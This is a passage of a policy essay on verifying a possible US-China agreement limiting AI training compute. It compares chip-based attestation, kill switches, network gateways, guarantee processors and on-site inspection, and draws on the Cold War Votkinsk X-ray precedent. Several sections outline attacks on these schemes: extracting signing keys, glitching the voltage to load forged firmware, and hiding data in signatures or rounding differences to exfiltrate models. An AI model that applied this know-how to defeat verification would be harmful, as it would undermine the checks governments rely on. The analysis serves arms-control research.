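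The host could log everything that leaves the building and show that the forged report isn't in the log, but the inspectors might answer that the host had deleted the entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could securely store a count of the reports they have produced. Inspectors who held more reports than the chip had counted would know that some were forged, but only if they trusted the counter, which the vendor also designed.

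The inspectors, for their part, fear that the host will extract the GPU's signing key and put it in an ordinary computer, which could sign innocent-looking reports while the real GPU trains a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that attackers can work out a chip's secrets from its power use and timing. Seals and cameras might reveal the attack.

A chip could instead generate its own key when someone first switches it on, so that the factory never has a copy. China would then have to trust the chip's random-number generator. If the generator could secretly produce only four billion different keys, each key would still look random, but the vendor could find it by trying them all.

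### The vendor's key records

The inspectors accept a signature only because the vendor has certified that the key belongs to a real chip. If ordered to, the vendor could certify a key that doesn't belong to any chip and use it to forge reports. It could also revoke all 10,000 certificates at once. The GPUs would keep running, but the inspectors would no longer accept their reports, and the host would appear to be breaking the agreement.

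The host could also abuse the records by bribing an employee to certify a few hundred extra keys, which would let it declare GPUs that were somewhere else.

Both governments could expose such changes by keeping dated copies of the records. They could also agree that nobody may revoke a key without the other side's consent. However, a stolen key would then remain valid while they argued, and Baker and colleagues consider secure revocation necessary because keys get stolen.

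### Signed firmware

Firmware gives the vendor the most power. A single signed update could make the chips misreport their work, copy parts of it into outgoing messages, or stop running on a chosen date. The update would change the firmware's fingerprint, but the vendor could add the new fingerprint to its list of approved versions.

Chinese engineers would have a better chance of noticing a backdoor if they could read the source code and rebuild the firmware from it. British inspectors found this very hard to do with Huawei's software. Even a matching fingerprint may mislead the engineers, because the firmware helps to measure itself and a malicious version could report the fingerprint of a clean one. Baker and colleagues propose taking some chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the first code to run.

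The inspectors have to worry that the host will install its own firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which an attacker replaces the firmware and briefly disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the replacement. Designers can make the chip repeat the check and compare the results, but such protections have a mixed record. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying firmware.

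### The checking service

If the vendor's own service checks the reports, American officials could order the vendor to reject accurate ones or stop checking them. They could also order it to approve false reports from American data centres, which would matter if the agreement covered both countries and Chinese inspectors relied on the same service.

Having the host do the checking would not protect the inspectors, since the host could approve anything. Instead, each side could check the same report on its own computers, and any disagreement would show that one result was wrong.

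They would still need a list of approved fingerprints that did not come from the vendor alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce it together by simulating a correct start-up on a protected computer, so that neither has to show the other its private code. But both would have to trust that computer, so they would still have the original problem on a smaller scale.

### The outgoing data channel

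A chip that reads the host's work could hide some of it in the reports. The host can inspect the text of a report, but many signature methods involve a random number, which a malicious chip could choose so that the signature carries a message. A chip that generated about 256 signatures could expect to find one whose last eight bits matched the byte it wanted to send. With 10,000 chips reporting every hour, that comes to

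10,000 × 24 × 1 byte = 240,000 bytes a day

At this rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11,000 years to leak, but a typical 32-byte encryption key would take only 32 reports. A signature method that allows only one valid signature per message would close this channel.

The host could abuse the channel by blocking reports or by sending out the results of forbidden work disguised as ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead of relying on the chips' own reports. A gateway would compute hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the data crossing the boundary and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the host kept the data. Inspectors could later pick a hash and demand the corresponding data, which a separate facility would check without showing it to them.

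The gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter on the optical fibre to the inspectors gives the host an identical copy of the traffic, so the host can confirm that only hashes leave. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the traffic with random numbers, since either side could hide messages there. To choose each number, both sides commit to a value before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. It releases data on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal by varying the gaps between transmissions.

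If inspectors rerun the AI's work and tolerate small rounding differences in the results, the host can still hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). With 10,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the host could smuggle out 2 megabits a second, or a one-terabyte model in about 46 days. Inspectors could shrink this leak by rerunning the work on identical hardware with the same software and settings, which for many systems already reproduces the output exactly. The gateway also can't detect forbidden work whose results stay inside, or a second cable that nobody has found. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested the full design.

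### How far sampling helps

If someone had altered 1% of the chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), provided the laboratory recognised every altered chip. If it recognised only half of them, the chance would drop to about 78%. At $30,000 a chip, destroying 300 would cost $9 million, or 3% of the installation's price.

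Sampling works fairly well for the American inspectors. A host that had tampered with only 100 chips would need about eight years to reach the training limit on them, so it would have to alter many more, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some. China's problem is harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that an attacker may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model. A sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that device.

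Sampling doesn't help in this way if the vendor designed a hidden function into every chip. All 300 would contain it and match the vendor's drawings, so inspectors who missed it in the first chip would probably miss it in the rest. Aarne and Petrie also suggest assigning chips to customers at random, which would stop a saboteur from steering a bad batch to China but wouldn't help if every chip had the hidden function. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects a chip well enough from design through manufacture, and recommends combining several and reserving the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

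### Four changes to the design and what they cost

Checking the reports on the host's premises would keep details of the work inside China and prevent a distant service from cutting the host off. Baker and colleagues describe a room where the inspectors supply, guard and operate the computers, while the host controls the cables and searches people as they leave. A metal screen could block radio signals. Both sides would have to pay for staff and equipment at every site, and the inspectors would have to protect their computers in a building the other side controls.

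If the host could also read each report before releasing it, the vendor would find it harder to hide stolen data in the report. But the host could hold back embarrassing reports, so the agreement would have to treat a missing report as a possible violation. The host's review would also cause a delay, which would ruin a location check that depends on an answer within a few milliseconds. The chip could instead answer location checks immediately with only a signature and send its usage report later.

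Requiring the host's consent to every update would reduce the danger from new firmware, though not from anything already in the chip. It would also put the inspectors at a disadvantage, because a host that refused an update could keep a vulnerability that let it falsify reports. One compromise would be to stop accepting reports from outdated firmware after a deadline but let the chips keep running.

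China would probably care most about removing any ability to disable the chips. Inspectors could then detect a violation but not stop it, and many writers on AI treaties want a way to stop violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include kill switches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips with many copies of a circuit that checks for a valid licence, so that even a skilled attacker would struggle to remove them all.

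A monitored data centre hardly needs a kill switch, because someone can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort. Chinese staff might refuse to do it, but on-site inspectors would see the refusal, and the United States could respond as it would to any other breach. This seems better than a kill switch that one government might misuse in a crisis. Still, China could not easily confirm that the vendor had left the kill switch out.

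### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving most of the checking to a separate device instead of improving the vendor's feature. It suggests sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" whose design anyone could examine. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could count the operations in a training run and sign a statement that the total was below a limit, without revealing the exact figure or the model.

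If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues propose isolating this circuit so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The AI chip's maker would then no longer control the key, the reporting firmware or the check. But the proposal can bring back the power to stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block a chip that had not received a firmware update for, say, three months. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down the data centre by withholding one. Requiring several governments to sign each update would make it harder to issue a hostile one, but also easier to block a necessary one. Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that can verify but not enforce, which fits the Chinese case better.

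The two governments would also have to agree on who designs the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie discuss the option of reviewing an existing design, but warn that reviewers may miss a subtle weakness like the one the NSA may have planted in Dual_EC_DRBG, an American encryption standard. They think a joint design would be safer because each side would have to justify every choice to the other.

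Rivals who could not work together might each supply a processor and make the device lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither rival could forge a report alone, but either could stop the chip by making its processor give a different answer. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority, which would require a third supplier that neither side could control.

Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. Aarne and Petrie use an increase from 5% to 10% to illustrate the cost of duplicate parts. None of these figures is based on a finished product. Building the system into new chips and waiting for them to displace older ones in leading AI work would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so work begun in January 2027 would finish between late 2030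 and late 2034. A device could be added to existing servers sooner, but it would be easier to bypass.

Even then, both sides would have to trust that the factories followed the agreed design and that the enclosure could withstand an attack by a government laboratory. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest US certification for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. But AI chips give off far more heat than those devices and are harder to seal. China would also still depend on the American GPU inside the enclosure. The guarantee processor could stop the GPU from sending out secrets but could not keep it running if a hidden timer switched it off.

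Such designs are at an early stage. The Hardware AI Governance Lab (HAIGL), an Oxford research group, said on its web page that it expected to release its first design profile for this kind of hardware in late 2026.

### The layered approach

Baker and colleagues would avoid depending on any one device. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips;
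- network taps, which sample the data that chips exchange;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The chips in the Chinese data centre might report that they were only answering customers' questions, but network taps could reveal the large, regular exchanges typical of training. Power meters could show that the chips were drawing more power than the declared work required, and an engineer might tell the inspectors about the forbidden training run. The same kinds of evidence would contradict a report forged by the vendor.

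The benefit of using several layers of verification depends on the layers failing independently. If three layers each missed 30% of violations for unrelated reasons, all three would miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they shared a flaw, they could all miss the same 30%. Nvidia makes network cards as well as chips, so if its cards served as the network taps, an order to the company could compromise two layers at once. China would want taps from another manufacturer, and the inspectors would not want Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides vet, with physical scans of all the devices and closer examination of a random sample.

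The paper acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to prove from tapped data that a data centre ran only the declared program. A tap could also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to sample the data or analyse it immediately. The paper considers the security features in current AI chips unlikely to be strong enough, and estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, the 10,000 chips in this example would cost $300 million.

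Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their value depends on whether employees are willing to speak and how well they lie. A Chinese engineer would risk a great deal by reporting a violation to Americans. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host country's permission, but the other side may dismiss it if the agencies refuse to reveal their source.

The inspectors would need these human sources anyway, because honest reports from 10,000 declared chips do not cover chips that China has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s. A secret site as large as the declared one would be close to that limit, and inspectors might miss a smaller one.

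## Whether Beijing or Washington could accept the other's hardware in an AI agreement

No agreement between the United States and China limits what either may compute, so neither has had to decide whether to trust data from the other's chips. Both would probably refuse to rely on a verification feature built by the other's chipmakers. They might accept foreign inspection equipment that stays outside the chips, since the Soviet Union accepted an American X-ray machine for inspections in 1990.

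### The case that Beijing would refuse

American lawmakers want location checks on Nvidia's chips mainly to keep those chips out of China, which is the purpose of the Chip Security Act. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes on-chip location reporting to support both export controls and verification. Under a treaty, chips in China would send much the same reports to the US government, which wrote the export controls. If the treaty collapsed, Washington would still have a record of where China's AI chips were and how heavily each site used them. It could use that record to help choose which companies to sanction or, in a war, which sites to bomb.

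A treaty would also expose the smugglers who supply about 22% of Chinese AI companies' computing power, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. Nvidia can presumably match a chip's identity to its first buyer, so declaring a smuggled chip would give American prosecutors a lead on whoever diverted it. Chinese companies would have to either expose their suppliers or violate the agreement from the start by hiding the chips. The two governments could agree on an amnesty, but Congress is moving in the opposite direction.

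Some American research would add to Beijing's suspicion. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they write that export controls make verification easier, because fewer governments need to take part if fewer have the chips. They also suggest that a secure American lead, protected by export controls, might make an agreement unnecessary, at least for a time. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether the verification scheme and the export controls were part of the same plan.

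To accept American hardware in an AI agreement, Beijing would have to trust the maker's keys, records, firmware, checking service and outgoing messages, even though Washington has already pressured Nvidia into changing its terms for foreign cloud companies.

### The case that Beijing could accept

Chinese companies already run much of their AI on American chips. If those chips contain a kill switch, China is exposed to it with or without a treaty. A verification feature would add a way for information to leave the data center, but if the Chinese host read each report before it was sent, the added risk would be smaller than the risk China already takes by using the chips.

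China has also accepted foreign processors under supervision, most clearly in the Jintide server chip. But Chinese engineers supervised that chip, while Americans would do the supervising under a treaty. A closer precedent is a 2004 understanding that lets American officials visit Chinese companies to check on exported goods. The Chinese commerce ministry arranges these visits, and American officials have complained of long delays.

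Unlike export controls, a treaty would give China something in return. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so a common limit on training would probably restrict them first. Chinese inspectors would gain access to American data centres. Beijing could also ask for a dependable supply of chips, though this might not tempt it much. In November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 chip, as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

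Beijing seems to have more reason to refuse a vendor's hardware feature if it would be the main evidence of compliance. If inspectors treated the feature as one source among several, a forged report alone could not establish that China had broken the agreement.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

No Chinese ministry appears to have said publicly whether it would accept chip-based verification of an AI agreement. Chinese state media have discussed such hardware mostly as a way to enforce export controls. In August 2025 Zeng, the Xinhua commentator, wrote that Washington was considering turning commercial hardware into "a tool for surveillance and control". CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, warned the same month that attackers could exploit embedded tracking. Both were criticising a law the United States would impose alone, so their objections might not extend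 to a treaty China had helped write.

Chinese leaders have been more positive about monitoring in general. In a 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" for AI. Before Xi met Trump in May, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Neither remark commits China to letting foreigners do the monitoring.

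In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (13 August 2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that rivals should build ways to check each other before they trust each other. She cites the seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections of the Cold War. She wants AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and suggests using cryptography to prove facts to outsiders without revealing the model. She complains that American safety terms have given export controls "a respectable name".

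Dong writes about testing and recording models and does not discuss verification features in chips, but she says verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". A feature that Nvidia designed and controlled could be continuous, but it would not be independent or jointly designed.

Dong's colleague Xiao Qian wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that government talks could build technical confidence. Their centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

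*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. Its co-authors are Chinese and Western researchers, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. The paper is probably the best evidence that Chinese experts will discuss the question with foreigners in some detail, but it does not bind their government.

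### The reverse problem of Huawei's chips

An American chip in a Chinese data centre suits American inspectors fairly well, because an American company vouches for the chip's reports and the Chinese host would have to defeat its security to falsify them. Huawei's AI chips would not give the inspectors this protection, because Beijing could tell Huawei to put a genuine signature on firmware that reported whatever Beijing wanted.

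Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia's chips in American data centres. They could not rely on Huawei's chips instead, because American data centres hardly use any. Vendor-built features could therefore give Washington some assurance about China but give Beijing almost none about the United States. Beijing would have little reason to sign an agreement that relied on those features.

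No American official appears to have said whether Washington would accept reports from Huawei's chips, but existing policy suggests that it would not. The FCC already blocks devices that contain certain Huawei chips because of who controls the company. In May 2025, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export rules, so American inspectors might need an exemption even to test one.

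A Huawei chip in an American telephone network might spy on Americans or stop working in a crisis, but one in a Chinese data centre could only mislead inspectors with false reports, which they could compare with other evidence. Washington could therefore accept the reports as a declaration by the Chinese government without treating Huawei's signature as evidence that they are true. Such declarations are useful because inspectors can test them and a proven lie would be a violation of the agreement.

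The problem will grow as China replaces American chips. Even if Beijing accepted a perfect verification feature in Nvidia's products, it would provide no information about a training run on Huawei's Ascend processors.

### The American X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range. A factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25. Missiles left the factory in sealed canisters, so the Soviets could have shipped an SS-20 disguised as an SS-25.

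The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gates. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II missile. The Americans could measure vehicles and look inside a few canisters a year. They could also install equipment to image a missile without damaging it, and they built a large X-ray machine called CargoScan.

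The CargoScan X-ray machine worried the Soviets because an image detailed enough to identify a missile could also reveal how the missile worked. The treaty allowed them to examine any equipment the inspectors brought and impound anything that could do more than the inspections required. The two governments also negotiated how the machine would operate.

The two sides still had some disagreements when the Americans were ready to use CargoScan in early 1990. In March, Soviet officials sent several missiles out of the factory without letting the inspectors X-ray them, and Washington protested that this violated the treaty. They resolved the dispute within weeks, and CargoScan went into service. Inspections under the treaty continued until 2001, as planned.

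The Soviets accepted a machine that their main enemy had built to look inside their missiles. They could examine the machine, it did only one thing, and it stood at the gate, where it could not alter or disable a missile. They also had their own inspectors in Utah. An AI agreement could reproduce most of these conditions with a sensor on a data centre's outgoing cable. A feature that the vendor builds into the chip is more like an American guidance computer inside a Soviet missile, which Moscow would surely have refused.

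The comparison has limits. Data leaves a data centre continuously, unlike the missiles that left Votkinsk one at a time. A few weeks without checks would also be more dangerous for an AI agreement, since a large data centre could reach a limit of 10^25 operations in about a month. Finally, Moscow wanted the treaty enough to tolerate the intrusion, while Beijing and Washington have not yet agreed on anything they would need to inspect.

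### Which methods need the least trust in the vendor

On-site inspection requires the least trust in the chips' makers. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave the building. They consider physical access a substitute for much of the technology that does not yet exist. But inspectors who only count chips cannot tell what the chips are computing, and they need the host's permission to enter.

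Governments can also gather some evidence without the other country's permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list satellite images, informers, and energy, customs and financial records as sources. They warn that a country could hide a data centre underground or place it inside a power station, where its electricity use would be less noticeable.

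Equipment outside the chip also requires little trust in the chip's maker. Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. Suppose that inspectors allow 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but connect the group to the rest of the world by a slow cable. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second for customers and a token takes 4 bytes, the group sends out about 8 megabits a second:

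128 × 2,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 8,200,000 bits a second

A 10-megabit cable could carry that. But training one model across many groups would require them to exchange updates repeatedly. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 2 bytes each, would need 200 billion bytes per exchange:

200,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 10,000,000 = 160,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

A large training run normally needs thousands of exchanges between groups of chips, so the cable would make it impractical. One group working alone would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations. Backdoors in the chips would not affect the limit, as long as nobody had installed a second cable. The main danger is that researchers will find ways to train models with much less communication.

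Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust and check that they get the same result. Rerunning 60 randomly chosen records would give about a 95% chance of catching a data centre that had falsified 5% of its records, provided that false records always failed the check. To make a false record pass, the host would generally have to do the declared work somewhere, which would use computing power it wanted for the forbidden work.

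Checking AI work by rerunning it still requires some trust in chip vendors, because the facility that reruns it needs chips too. Inspectors could use both Nvidia and Huawei chips so that neither vendor controlled every result, but they would then have to tolerate small rounding differences between the two, and the host could hide data in those differences. The facility would also handle each side's secret models, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

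The two sides could also jointly design a device such as the guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version for existing chips in under two years. But the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Following an initiative that began in 1996, American and Russian laboratories developed a detector that would confirm that a sealed container held plutonium while showing inspectors only red or green lights. They demonstrated it in 2009, but the two countries never used it to verify warheads.

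| Method | Trust needed in the chip's maker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Very little | Cannot see what chips compute, or enter undeclared sites |
| Sensors and limits outside the chip | Little | Hidden cables, and new ways to train with less communication |
| Repeated computation in a trusted facility | Some | Both sides must trust a building that handles their secrets |
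| Jointly built devices | Some | Slow to develop, and the vendor's chip remains inside |
| Vendor-built features | Nearly complete | The vendor's government can order false reports |

A strict agreement could combine all of these methods. *Article VII*, from a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let an international agency choose from inspectors, cameras, outside measurements, features on the chips and repeated computation. Because the chip features are optional, China could in principle accept the scheme without them.

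### The AI dialogue agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials had held only one round of formal AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, before the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume them. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the Geneva round made no meaningful progress and that diplomats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. Critics quoted there expect Beijing to use new talks to complain about export controls, a complaint that would be relevant if verification depended on American chips.

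When Xi visited the White House in September, the two sides agreed to hold what Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement.

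On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has publicly come to verification, judging by his remarks in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but exchanging advice would not let either side check the other's models. The incident channel was still not working a week later, according to a Reuters report relayed in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

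Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Chip-based verification would hardly help, because a signed record of what a chip computed cannot show whether an officer thought about a recommendation before approving it.

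Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would make an international inspectorate hard to negotiate while he is president. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support for now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

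The two governments also know too little about their own AI companies. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million. China has broader powers over its companies but no specialised central body for AI safety. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take both countries a long time.
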